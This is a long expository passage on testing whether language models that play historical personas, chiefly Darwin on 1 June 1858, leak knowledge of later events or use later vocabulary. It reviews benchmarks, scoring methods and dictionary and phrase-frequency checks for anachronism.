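Some users want a persona to discuss things from after its date. A pupil may ask Darwin about DNA, and visitors ask the digital Roosevelt about social media. An answer in character can be useful even though the real person could never have given it. A tester can still limit what the persona knows. Song and colleagues include scenarios that move a character into another era, but the character must respond from the assigned stage of their story without referring to later chapters. Similarly, the Darwin of 1 June could visit a modern laboratory and marvel at it without knowing what Wallace had written.

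The prompt has to state which rule applies. If the prompt is only "You are Charles Darwin" and the user asks when the *Origin* appeared, the model has to guess whether to answer 1859, as someone revising for an exam would want, or to reply as Darwin would have before the book was published. Even if two models could both keep to 1858 when told to, one might give later facts in 5 per cent of its replies and the other in 60 per cent because they guess differently. Running the same questions with and without the rule shows how many of the later facts come from guessing.

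Researchers have written strict prompts for this purpose, though mostly for answering questions or forecasting rather than role-play. A prompt by Gao and colleagues, reproduced in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), limits the model to knowledge "publicly available" before a chosen year and tells it to assume it never learned anything later. The prompt in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) also tells the model to omit any information whose date is uncertain.

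A persona's knowledge should be limited to what had reached that person by the chosen date, rather than to everything publicly available. A limit based on public availability would exclude Darwin's own unpublished theory and include newspapers he had never read. A prompt for him could read: "It is 1 June 1858. You know only what has reached you by today. If asked about the future, say what you expect. If you do not recognise something, say so."

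### Modern questions, disclaimers and translation

Most people who question the persona will use modern English, and a Darwin who couldn't understand it would be useless. The simplest solution is to write the questions in words current in 1858. Where that is impractical, the prompt can let him understand the visitor's ordinary language without recognising things that came after 1858. He can then answer when asked for his "take" on heredity, but if asked about genes, he says that he does not know the word, and he may guess from the context that the visitor means inheritance. Repeating "genes" to ask what it means shouldn't count against him, because the visitor introduced the word, but using genes to explain inheritance should.

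The rule needs to distinguish three kinds of disclaimer. Darwin could have said "We do not yet know what causes variation", since he admitted to Gray that his conclusions on the subject were very partial. "In 1858 the gene has not yet been discovered" fails because it reveals knowledge of a later discovery. "As Darwin, I would not know about that" contains no later fact, but a tester should record it separately as a break in character.

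A persona who spoke another language can answer in it, or the specification can say that the replies are translations. Modern words are excusable in a translation, as in the simulated Caesar's English. Later facts, institutions and attitudes still count as anachronisms, because a translator who put a later law or discovery into a speech would be adding to it.

### Famous, obscure and typical people

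Darwin suits this kind of test because so much of the evidence about him has a date. But a model has probably been trained on much of that evidence, along with the biographies. If the simulated Darwin correctly says that he went to Moor Park for the water cure in April, the model may be repeating a letter rather than inferring what Darwin would say. It may also be imitating the popular image of him.

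Sturgeon and colleagues show how much a model can add to what a prompt says about a famous person. They gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 questions and answers about a persona's life without naming the person. With all 32, the model took on the right identity in about half of its replies on average. The rate was 80 to 100 per cent for better-known figures and zero for more obscure ones. A detailed prompt that named the person worked for all fifteen personas. So a model can play somebody obscure, but the prompt has to supply much more information about them.

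Covington would make a good obscure subject because a model is unlikely to have memorised much about him. Darwin's letter to him shows that he has eight children and fears that a change in the road will hurt trade in his town, Pambula. He can't have read that letter by 1 June, because it was still on its way to Australia. But a tester has little to check the model's answers against, so it is useful to include both well-known and obscure subjects. Song and colleagues similarly added two little-read novels to their test, *He Knew He Was Right* and *The Odd Women*. Describing the character's stage helped with those too, so familiarity with famous books does not explain the whole benefit.

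A typical member of a group, such as the nurse, has no biography to memorise or contradict, so a model playing her can invent a ward sister or a brother in the navy without making an error. Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado encountered this when one of their Iron Age characters mentioned the Atuatuci, a real tribe described by Caesar that was not in the character's supplied memories. They accepted the detail as free of anachronism but did not treat it as historical evidence.

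Unlike a single persona, a group of personas can be tested on whether its answers come in the right proportions. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared simulated Koreans with a national survey in which use of generative AI rose from 13.7 per cent in 2024 to 31.6 per cent in 2025. When Google's Gemini played the simulated people and answered the 2024 questions, it overstated AI use by 26.2 percentage points against the 2024 survey, but by only 7.3 against the 2025 one.

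This looks like a panel answering as if it were a year later, although no single member said anything impossible. The cause is unclear because the study could not separate the influence of Gemini's training data, which ran to January 2025, from that of the persona descriptions, which another model had written in early 2026.

### Living people

The persona's date for a simulation of a living person, often called a *digital twin*, is also the date of the latest record used to build it. A twin built from an interview in March 2025 should not know who won an election that autumn. If its makers add a blog post from 2026, the date moves to 2026, but the opinions from the interview are by then about a year old. A tester should keep the date of each record and not assume that the person still holds every earlier view.

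People's answers to the same questions can change within two weeks. According to *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026), Park and colleagues built simulations of people from two-hour interviews and surveys. The simulations matched the people's answers to a large American social survey 72.8 per cent of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 79.5 per cent of the time. A simulation may therefore disagree with the person it is based on without having made an error about time.

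A twin may also be less individual than it looks. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found an average accuracy of 0.748 for twins given rich personal data and 0.746 for twins given only demographic facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.20 between people and twins built from more than 500 of their answers. If a twin defaults to a typical person of the same age and sex, it may also default to the period best represented in the model's training data.

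Some studies do take account of dates. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) fixes the year by inserting an exchange in which an interviewer asks what year it is and the simulated person answers, for example, "2007". *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses sixteen survey rounds from April 2020 to January 2021. It prompts the twins with and without the date, and with and without pandemic news from that time, to measure the effect of each. These designs test whether a date changes the answers, but they don't check the answers for knowledge from after that date.

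Researchers can check simulations of named politicians against the public record. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), simulated members used facts from the real politicians' lives to argue plausibly for positions those politicians had not taken in the vote. Such a reply misrepresents the person even if every fact in it has the right date.

When a persona is scored on how well it predicts a person's later answers, using knowledge from after its date can raise its score. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) builds personas from what members of a survey panel said before 2023 and tests them on what the same people said in 2023 and 2024. This keeps the later answers out of the persona, but the model may have been trained on news from those years, which could help it predict how people's opinions changed.

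One remedy is to ask about events that came after the model's training. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) did this with simulated reactions to European Central Bank press conferences. For conferences from January 2025 to March 2026, which the model could not have read about, disagreement among the simulated reactions still had a correlation of 0.43 with market volatility, though the model did worse than on earlier conferences. The same check is impossible for Darwin, because everything that happened to him after 1 June 1858 came before the model's training.

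## Asking about what came later

To find out whether a model playing Charles Darwin on 1 June 1858 draws on its knowledge of his later life, a tester has to ask questions that give it a chance to do so. The five questions below are in rough order of difficulty.

| Question to Darwin | What he could say | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Have you had your DNA tested? | He does not know the word | Nobody has discovered DNA yet |
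| Has Mr Wallace written about natural selection? | Not as far as he knows | Yes, in an essay he posted from the East |
| How did you feel when the Linnean Society heard your paper alongside Mr Wallace's? | He knows of no such meeting | He was at home, grieving for his son |
| What was it like to command the *Beagle*? | Captain FitzRoy commanded her | A description of life as captain |
| What form will your book on species take? | A long work, well short of finished | A single volume, written quickly as an abstract |

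The question about DNA is as easy a test as asking a Roman about Python, and *CHARM*'s questions about modern concepts are similar. The question about Wallace is harder because it contains no modern word and Darwin knows him, so the model has to keep track of when events happened.

"Have you read Mr Wallace's paper?" would be a bad question, because Darwin had read an earlier paper by Wallace and could truthfully say yes. If the prompt states that no essay from Wallace has arrived, the model can repeat that, so a tester will learn more by asking about the Linnean Society.

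The Linnean Society question presupposes that the meeting took place, and a model that tends to agree with its user may accept the premise without drawing on later knowledge. An evaluator can check for this by asking the same question about an invented meeting, at which the Society heard Darwin's paper alongside one by Henry Walter Bates, a naturalist then collecting in the Amazon. If the persona describes his feelings about both meetings, he is suggestible. If he remembers Wallace's paper but is puzzled by Bates's, the model is probably using its knowledge of July 1858.

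The *Beagle* question tests the same suggestibility with a false premise about the past. The premise has to be about the past so that Darwin can correct it, since he has no way of correcting a mistake about 1859.

### Checking that a question is fair

A model can leak later facts only if it learned them in training. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), who tested in *ExAnte* whether models can answer as if from an earlier date, therefore first asked each model to date events with no restriction, and dropped the events it could not date. Two annotators also removed events that people could have predicted, such as scheduled ones, so that a correct answer would indicate memory rather than good judgement. For a Darwin persona, the first check would be to ask the model, out of character, when Wallace's essay arrived. This check matters most for obscure people such as Syms Covington, because a persona's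 silence about the future may just mean that the training data did not cover it.

The tester also has to check that each event happened after the date given to the model. *ExAnte* includes an example in which today is 28 January 2012 and the question is when the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* ran aground off Italy. The ship ran aground on 13 January, so a correct answer would not leak later knowledge. This may be only a slip in the example, but a few such slips in a test would make a model that keeps to its given date appear to leak.

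Events soon after the persona's date are harder to keep out of its answers than later ones. When Liu and colleagues set the persona's date a year before an event, GPT-4o still gave the event's true date 12.1 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 34.0 per cent at a month before the event and 67.3 per cent at a week. Adding an instruction not to use later information reduced these figures to 3.5, 9.5 and 38.0 per cent.

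The effect is weaker over a span of years. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* asked a model whether each of 900 wars, battles and other events from the thirteenth century onwards had ever occurred. The model could date all of them. Under a plain cutoff prompt, Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered "no" 74.9 per cent of the time when the cutoff fell nine years before the event, and 67.3 per cent when it fell in the same year. A model playing Darwin may therefore correctly deny knowing of his *Descent of Man*, published in 1871, but still wrongly show knowledge of events from July 1858.

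### TimeChara

In *TIMECHARA*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024) built a large test of this kind from four series of novels that models have learned well: *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. They placed 14 characters at particular points in their stories, such as Hermione at Christmas in her first year at school, and used a largely automated process to write 10,895 interview questions.

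The questions fall into four types. A future question is about something that has not happened yet, such as asking first-year Harry Potter who his wife is. Two other types are about past events, one for events the character attended and one for events the character missed. Ron was there when Harry received the Invisibility Cloak and Hermione was not, so they should answer the same question about that moment differently. The fourth type tests general knowledge of the past, such as who Dobby is, and includes questions with false premises, such as asking Harry, who is in Gryffindor, "How did you become Slytherin?"

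Many of the future questions used the same templates as the questions about attended and missed events, such as "Tell me your feelings when" followed by a summary of the event, so their wording gave the model no hint about whether the event had happened yet.

GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply was consistent with what the character knew. Ahn and colleagues gave it a label stating, for instance, that the event lay in the character's future, so it did not have to work that out itself. On 300 replies that they also marked by hand, judges with these labels were considerably more accurate than judges relying on their memory of the books.

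The main experiment used 600 of the questions. The prompt named the character and the moment and included an instruction not to mention anything later. GPT-4o still kept to the character's knowledge on only 46 per cent of future questions, against 90 per cent of questions about events the character had attended. The older GPT-3.5 did so on 29 per cent of future questions.

Several common techniques barely improved GPT-4 Turbo's score on future questions. It scored 46.5 per cent with the basic prompt and between 47 and 48.5 per cent when Ahn and colleagues asked it to think step by step, showed it examples or let it revise its answer. Giving it relevant passages from the whole series lowered the score to 33.5 per cent, presumably because some of those passages came from later in the story.

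Splitting up the task did help. In Ahn and colleagues' Narrative-Experts method, the model first acts as a temporal expert, which identifies the book and chapter that a question refers to and decides whether they lie in the character's future. If they do, the prompt for the final answer includes a warning not to answer the question or mention later facts. Otherwise, a spatial expert decides whether the character was present, and the prompt includes a warning if the character was absent. Both experts are the same model with different instructions. Another version also supplies passages from the books, but only from before the character's date.

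| Questions answered consistently by GPT-4o (per cent) | Basic prompt | Two experts | Experts and earlier passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future events | 46.0 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Past events the character missed | 74.0 | 84.0 | 89.0 |
| Past events the character attended | 90.0 | 83.0 | 86.0 |
| General knowledge of the past | 65.5 | 68.5 | 79.5 |

The score for attended events fell because the experts sometimes mistakenly warned the model against using knowledge the character had. The method also depends on a question referring to an identifiable event. A question about the form of Darwin's book mentions no later event, so a temporal expert would have nothing to date and would probably not flag it.

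The judge also scored each reply from 1 to 7 for how well it expressed the character's personality. GPT-4o's average fell from 6.26 to 6.02 when it used the two experts. Ahn and colleagues observed that the judge seemed to favour characters who disclosed things freely, even things they could not have known. A Harry who talks fondly about his wife shows more of himself than one who says he has no idea what the interviewer means. A tester who combined personality and knowledge in one score would therefore be rewarding some of the leaks.

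### Newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave an expanded set of *ExAnte*'s date questions to three of the best models of early 2026. They measured how often each model revealed the true date of an event.

| Model | 1 day before the event | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
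| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% |

Some of the leaks at a one-day gap may be lucky guesses, because a model that names a date close to the one in the prompt has a fair chance of being right. Guessing cannot explain Gemini's results, which hardly depend on the gap.

Ding and colleagues also found that "Assume today is May 1, 2009" was less effective at keeping out later knowledge than "Use only information available before May 1, 2009", although both set the same limit. Stating the limit before the question worked better than stating it afterward. Persona prompts tend to resemble the weaker wording, since they give the model an identity and a date and leave it to infer what it should not know.

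Zhang (2026) tested still newer models on a slightly different problem in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, which put the forbidden information in the prompt itself. In a typical scene, two people discuss where they have hidden an object, the prompt states that the character could not hear them or does not speak their language, and a companion then asks the character what the two said. The character should not know, just as Darwin should not know about the meeting of 1 July, but the model has just read the secret and does not need to remember it from training.

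Zhang's design corrects for lucky guesses by giving each scene a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. A mirror in the warehouse might become a glove in the sewer. The score is the rate at which replies mention their own scene's fact minus the rate at which they mention the twin's. A character who always guesses "the warehouse" gains nothing, because the guess raises the score in one scene and lowers it equally in the other.

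Across eleven open-weight models, the score was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 for speech the character could not hear. Most of the leading commercial models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point, and Claude Opus 5.5 at or below 5.4. They used information the character was allowed to have in about 99 per cent of replies, so refusing to talk does not explain their low scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did worse, scoring 26 points when the prompt only listed the languages the character spoke.

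These good results partly depended on how Zhang arranged the prompt. Changing the instructions, character description, scene layout and question together raised the score for unheard speech from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other four commercial models stayed at or below 1 point. A tester should therefore ask Darwin the same questions under several prompt arrangements before concluding that a model keeps to its date.

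It is also uncertain how far Zhang's results apply to historical role-play. A statement that a character could not hear a conversation specifies exactly what the model should leave out. If the prompt gives only a date, the model has to work out what to exclude from everything it has read.

### Events that the question never mentions

In a hindsight question, neither the question nor a good answer mentions the later event. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a model with a simulated cutoff of 2018 in which year the Tokyo Olympics take place. The Games took place in 2021 because of COVID-19, but in 2018 they were scheduled for 2020. A model that answers 2021 has used its knowledge of the pandemic, although the question doesn't mention it.

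Gao and colleagues wrote 689 such questions, along with 675 about facts that changed and 303 about new words or words with new meanings. A factual question might ask who the American president was as of 2022, and a question about meaning might ask what "TikTok" meant as of about 2010, when the word referred only to the sound of a clock. They tested DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o with two strict cutoff prompts. The average success rate was about 82.5 per cent on facts and 70 per cent on meanings, but only 19.2 per cent on questions that depended on an unmentioned event.

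Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on this last group. DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.3 per cent with one of the prompts, against 15.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's o3 scored 47.8 per cent against GPT-4o's 14.4. This may be because the extra reasoning lets a model work out what people would have expected, instead of repeating what was in its training data.

The scoring was generous, however. For facts and hidden events, Gao and colleagues counted any change of answer after the cutoff prompt as a success. That is reasonable if there are only two possible answers, but with more options a model could switch from 2021 to 2024 and pass. For meanings, they compared numerical representations of the model's definitions before and after the prompt, and counted a success if the later one was closer to the old sense. A definition of "TikTok" could pass while still describing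 a video app, as long as it was slightly closer to the clock-related sense than the earlier definition.

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* rescored the questions about hidden events, counting only answers that were correct under the cutoff. With one of the original prompts, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 56.7 per cent when any change counted to 50.5 per cent under the stricter scoring. Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell from 51.4 to 39.0 per cent.

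Even the lenient score for GPT-4o is about four times what Gao and colleagues reported for the same prompt. The later study used only questions that every model could answer without a cutoff, which may account for part of the rise. A model that already dates the Games to 2020 would give the same answer when told to forget the pandemic, and the original scoring would count this as a failure. But GPT-4o's score on the factual questions fell from 85.5 to 64.7 per cent, so the choice of questions is unlikely to be the whole explanation. All three models in the later study still scored lower on hidden events than on facts, but the gap was much smaller than the one between 82.5 and 19.2 per cent.

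Asking a model to think step by step also does not replace training it to reason. This instruction cut GPT-4o's strict score on hidden events from 50.5 to 25.1 per cent, possibly because the model recalled later facts in its intermediate steps. A short prompt that made the model restate its cutoff before answering raised the score.

The question about Darwin's book works like the one about the Olympics. He was still writing the much longer *Natural Selection*. Wallace's essay later made him put it aside for the one-volume abstract that became the *Origin*. If the simulated Darwin says he is planning a one-volume summary of his argument that leaves out most of his evidence, the model is probably working back from the book he eventually published.

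The date of publication is much less revealing. Darwin's estimate in his December 1857 letter to Wallace points to the end of 1859 or later, so a persona who says "perhaps the winter after next" could have got this from the letter. Only a more exact answer, such as November 1859, would be suspicious. A good hindsight question needs an outcome that differed from the persona's expectation, and evidence of both.

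Even an answer about a short book is not conclusive. Lyell urged Darwin in 1856 to publish a brief sketch of his theory, and Darwin started one before it grew into the long work. A reply that mentions this sketch as a plan he gave up would be well informed. It is safer to ask the question many times, in different words, and see how often the persona describes the book he was actually writing.

### Forecasts that are too good

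Another way to look for hindsight is to ask for many predictions and check whether they are more accurate than they should be without it, much as Porphyry did with the Book of Daniel. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 477 questions from a forecasting website, such as whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. They separated questions settled before the earliest of their nine models' training cutoffs from those settled after the latest. They told every model to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023.

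A forecast is a probability *p*, and the outcome *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Li and colleagues measured the error with the Brier score:

B = (*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both groups of questions. They did much better on the questions whose answers they had probably seen, and the instruction removed only 48 per cent of the difference.

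Human forecasters did about equally well on both groups of questions, scoring 0.232 and 0.243 on predictions from the first two weeks of each question, which suggests that the older questions were not simply easier. A comparison between two models also suggests that having the outcomes in the training data helped. On questions settled in the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead on questions whose outcomes neither model could have known.

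Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed most of this. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would reach a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024, a Gemini model gave a probability of 4 per cent and explained that such ceasefires are rare. The prediction was right, but a sensible person with no later knowledge might have given the same answer. In the three models trained for long reasoning, 98.8 per cent of explanations contained no explicit reference to anything after the cutoff, yet these models had a larger unexplained advantage than the other six. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* proposes splitting the reasons for a prediction into single claims and dating each one. This would catch a model that cites a treaty ratified after the cutoff, but it could easily miss one that uses later knowledge to choose a probability and then justifies it with earlier facts.

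The two tests measure different things, which may explain why Gao and colleagues, unlike Li and colleagues, found that reasoning models were better at setting later events aside. The expected answer to the Olympics question is obvious once a model looks for it, and reasoning helps it do so. A forecast has no standard answer, and a model whose training data includes the outcome can reason its way towards it. Li and colleagues compared only three reasoning models, so the difference between the groups could also reflect the particular models chosen.

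The instruction worked best on business questions, where it closed 91 per cent of the difference, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If so, when a model plays Darwin, knowledge of the *Origin* should be harder to suppress than knowledge of the botanist Robert Brown's death, and a test using only famous events will make a model look worse than a test using minor ones.

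A tester could ask Darwin for the chance that he will publish a book on species by the end of 1859. Given what he had told Wallace, 30 per cent would be a believable answer, with a Brier score of 0.49. An answer of 95 per cent would score 0.0025. One excellent forecast may be luck, so the test needs dozens of them, including some about events that surprised everyone. Nobody kept scores for forecasters in 1858, so the tester has to choose events for which letters or newspapers record what people expected.

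### Personas who know too little

A persona can pass every question about the future by claiming to know nothing. "I could not say" is the right answer for a Darwin who is asked about the Linnean Society meeting before it has happened. But if he says the same about his voyage on the *Beagle*, which he has already made, the model has made the opposite error to anachronism. This error is called over-abstention, and it occurs when a persona denies knowing something the real person knew.

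*Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors with multiple-choice questions about eight novels. The character could have known the answer to 2,442 questions but not to 1,944 others, where the right choice was "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge". The questions tested a system that gives each character a memory of the scenes they took part in and a store of facts, each marked with the characters who could know it.

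The complete system answered 68.1 per cent of the first group correctly and declined 81.2 per cent of the second. When Tang and colleagues removed the store of facts, the system declined more of the questions it should have declined, 93.1 per cent, but answered only 10.8 per cent of those it should have answered. A more ordinary system, which looks up relevant passages without checking who could know them, answered 63.8 per cent of the first group but declined only 10 per cent of the second.

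To prevent a system from doing well by always refusing or always answering, Tang and colleagues combined the two results in a weighted harmonic mean:

score = (*n*₁ + *n*₂) / (*n*₁/*a*₁ + *n*₂/*a*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the shares of each that the system got right. If either share is close to zero, so is the score. The version without the store of facts scored 17.8 per cent, although it got about 47 per cent of all the questions right. The complete system scored 73.3 per cent.

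A model can also avoid leaks by giving a useless answer. In another part of *ExAnte*, Liu and colleagues asked models to predict the share prices of seven technology companies a year ahead. They counted a prediction as a leak if its error was less than 3 per cent of the starting price. An instruction not to use later information reduced GPT-4o's leak rate from 86.6 to 7.2 per cent. However, the average distance between its predictions and those of human analysts rose from about 72 to about 491 dollars, so its predictions were not reasonable ones for the earlier date. Gemini 1.5 Pro did much better. Its leak rate fell from 36.2 to 5.9 per cent, and its average distance from the analysts rose only from about 78 to 85 dollars.

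Each question to Darwin about the future therefore needs to be paired with one about the past, on a subject so similar that no simple rule can answer both. The question of whether Wallace has written about natural selection is paired with whether he and Darwin have exchanged letters, which they had. The question about the form of the book is paired with how much of it Darwin has written. A model that denies everything about Wallace will fail the first pair, and one that treats any mention of the book as an anachronism will fail the second.

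The partner questions should use the same tenses and tone as the others, and the tester should mix the two kinds so that the order doesn't reveal which kind comes next. With 20 questions of each kind, a model playing Darwin that always says it does not know gets 20 out of 20 on the future and none on the past. The average of its two scores is 50 per cent, but their harmonic mean is zero.

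## Testing words and style against dated texts

A model playing Darwin can decline every question about the future and still use English that nobody spoke in 1858. He might call himself a scientist with an interest in genetics and sum up his theory as "survival of the fittest". He has mentioned no later event, so questions about Wallace or the *Origin* would not expose the mistake, and the tester has to compare his words with texts from the period.

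### First recorded uses

Historical dictionaries such as the *Oxford English Dictionary* (OED) print dated quotations for each sense of a word, beginning with the earliest their editors have found. The simplest test is to look up every word in a reply and flag any sense first recorded after the persona's date. Checking only the spelling would miss new senses of old words, such as "mouse" for a computer device in a reply written as Darwin.

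The first recorded quotation of a word does not show when the word came into use. *Dates and Dating of Sources and Entries* (2020), a note on an etymology website, points out that most terms start in speech, which leaves no record, and that most printed texts are still not digitised. Editors have also read texts from some periods more thoroughly than others.

Williams (2023), in *Antedating (in) the Oxford English Dictionary*, compared about 96,000 revised OED entries with their 1989 versions to measure how often the dictionary's dates change. In the early 2000s, revision gave roughly 40 per cent of entries an earlier first date. By 2013 the figure had reached 66 per cent, and it has stayed above 60 since, largely because editors can now search huge collections of scanned books and newspapers. Across all the entries compared, 9.8 per cent had their first date moved back by a century or more.

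Such changes can reverse a verdict. A brochure from the Oxford English Dictionary lists "bloke" among the words with new dates. Its first record moved from 1861 to 1839, so a checker using the older date would have wrongly flagged the word in 1858 speech. Victorian sources are especially unreliable for dating first use. Williams found that when the 1989 edition took its first quotation from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or the *Daily News*, the editors have since found an earlier one three times out of four.

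Revision can also move a word's first date later. This happened to between 12 and 15 per cent of revised entries, for instance because an editor redated a manuscript or decided that an early quotation did not really illustrate the word. An early record may also come from someone who coined the word independently and whom nobody copied, which makes it weak evidence of what people could have said centuries later.

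A tester should therefore give little weight to a gap of a few decades, unless other evidence shows when the word appeared. Such evidence is most common for scientific terms, because scientists tend to say so when they use a word their colleagues don't know.

The word "genetics" can be dated using a letter from 1905, when Cambridge was considering a professorship in the study of inheritance. The biologist William Bateson complained in the letter that no word in common use described the subject. He wrote that such a word was "badly wanted" and that "Genetics" might do. Cambridge University Library's *Naming 'genetics'* reproduces the passage. The letter is better evidence than a first quotation because it also shows that a specialist looked for an existing word and could not find one. If a model playing Darwin in 1858 uses "genetics" in this sense, it is using the word 47 years too early.

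Every word in "survival of the fittest" is old, so a checker has to look up the whole phrase. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest*, the philosopher Herbert Spencer introduced it in October 1864 as another way of saying "natural selection". A gap of only six years would normally be too short to rely on, but Spencer was offering a substitute for a term that Darwin had not yet published on 1 June 1858. In his letter to Wallace of 5 July 1866, Darwin agrees that the expression has advantages and says that this "had not occurred to me till reading your letter". He added the phrase to later editions of the *Origin*. It presumably appears beside Darwin's name many times in a model's training data, which makes it a likely mistake.

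Flagging "scientist" as impossible in 1858 would be a false alarm, though the word may sound just as modern. The Cambridge scholar William Whewell had put it into print 24 years earlier, in March 1834, only three years after Darwin left Cambridge. *Second Oldest Occurrence of "Scientist"* (Shapiro, 2022) reports another use that August, in a journal from Bengal that mentions an expedition of scientists, "as they are called at Cambridge".

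Darwin probably would not have called himself a scientist. The Conversation's *How man of science was dumped in favour of scientist* reports that most British researchers of the nineteenth century preferred "man of science". In 1894 Darwin's ally Thomas Huxley said that "scientist" must be about as pleasing a word as "electrocution". Americans had taken up the word by the 1870s. The dictionary test accepts "scientist" from both Darwin and an American chemist of 1880, although the chemist is more likely to have used it. To tell the two cases apart, a tester needs to know how common a word was.

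### Words that existed but were rare

In *Making Downton more traditional* (February 2012), the historian Ben Schmidt checked the scripts of *Downton Abbey*, a television drama about an English country house, whose second season takes place around the First World War. Journalists had already looked up phrases that sounded wrong to them, but Schmidt looked up every two-word phrase in Google's counts of words and phrases in digitised books by year of publication.

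For each phrase he compared its frequency in recent books with its frequency in books of the period:

*r* = *f*(1990s) / *f*(1910s)

Here *f* is the number of times the phrase occurs in a decade's books, divided by the total number of two-word phrases in those books. Dividing by the total corrects for the far larger number of books from the 1990s. If "heart attack" appears 50 times per ten million phrases in recent text and once per ten million in text from the 1910s, *r* is 50, which is about what Schmidt reports. Phrases that never occur in the period need a separate list, because calculating their ratio would mean dividing by zero.

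Schmidt found 34 phrases in the season that appear in no English-language book from 1912 to 1921. Another 26 did appear but were at least 100 times as common in recent books, and a further 260 were at least 10 times as common. Some were clear mistakes. A character trades on the black market, a term that Schmidt dates to 1941, and a chauffeur escapes conscription because of a heart murmur whose medical name dates from the 1950s. But the phrases missing from the period also include "unicorn if", which is not distinctively modern. Schmidt counts about 3,200 different two-word phrases in an episode, so a few will be missing from any collection of books by chance, and a person has to read the list to find the real mistakes.

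The most revealing phrase was "I need to", which nobody would have thought to look up. The characters say it about 8 times, and they say "I must" 24 times. In books of the period, "I must" was 300 times as common as "I need to". At that rate, a season with 24 uses of "I must" should contain 0.08 uses of "I need to", or one in about twelve seasons. The scripts contain roughly a hundred times as many. Any one of these characters could have said "I need to", so no single use is an anachronism, and the error can only be found by counting.

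Language Hat's *Prochronisms* quotes Schmidt's working rule, which is to call a word an anachronism if it is "extraordinarily unlikely" that a person of the time would have used it, even if it is not impossible. The rule suits role-play tests well because a tester can collect hundreds of replies and see how often a word appears. If a model playing Darwin says "scientist" once in 200 replies, it hardly matters, but if it says the word in every third reply and never says "man of science" or "naturalist", it is using the vocabulary of a later period.

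The share of old-fashioned phrases in a whole text is harder to interpret, because even genuine texts do not reach 100 per cent. About half the phrases in *Downton Abbey* were more common in 1917 than in 1995. More than a third of the dialogue in a Marx Brothers film from 1933 is more common today than it was then. Edith Wharton's *The Age of Innocence*, written around 1920 and set in the 1870s, scored only 40 per cent, although she had grown up in the period. Her score is only loosely comparable with *Downton*'s, because the two dates are fifty years apart in her case and nearly eighty in *Downton*'s. Schmidt also later warned that scores for different periods are difficult to compare. A tester should instead run the same calculation on real texts from the persona's own date, such as Darwin's letters of 1858.

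An average can also hide an important error. Dan Hemmens, a reader of Schmidt's post, made up the line "In 1914 I sold the whole bally lot on the black market". Most of the line is good period slang, so it would get a respectable average, but nobody in 1914 would have said it. It is better to report the worst phrases separately from the overall share.

The choice of later period also matters. Many of the mistakes in *Downton Abbey* were vocabulary from the Second World War, which its writers apparently confused with that of the First. "In short supply" was about 250 times as common in the second war as in the first. A phrase that spread in the 1940s and had faded by the 1990s could get a low ratio when the 1910s are compared with the 1990s. For Darwin, it would make sense to compare the 1850s with several later decades, including the 1870s and 1880s, when much was written about him.

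Word frequencies sometimes point to a difference in thought. An earl in *Downton Abbey* wonders whether his daughter would prefer "a more traditional set up". Schmidt objects that a real earl would have considered a thing traditional or not, rather than more or less so. *Chronologic*, by Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, compares a sentence from an 1888 medical textbook, "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular ...", with a language model's statement that the "primary driver" of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation. Both words in "primary driver" existed in 1888, but the combination is rare before 1960. Unlike "the real cause", it also allows for other causes. A frequency count can draw attention to the difference, but a historian has to decide whether it means anything.

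### Predicting when someone wrote a passage

Lists of words and phrases leave out much of what makes prose sound old, such as the length of its sentences or how it orders an argument. A *date classifier*, a model trained on thousands of passages with known dates to estimate when a new passage was written, can use these features too. Its makers should keep each author's work entirely in the training material or entirely in the test material, as Underwood, Qiu and colleagues did. Otherwise the classifier may learn to recognise an individual author's style, such as Dickens's, instead of the style of the 1850s.

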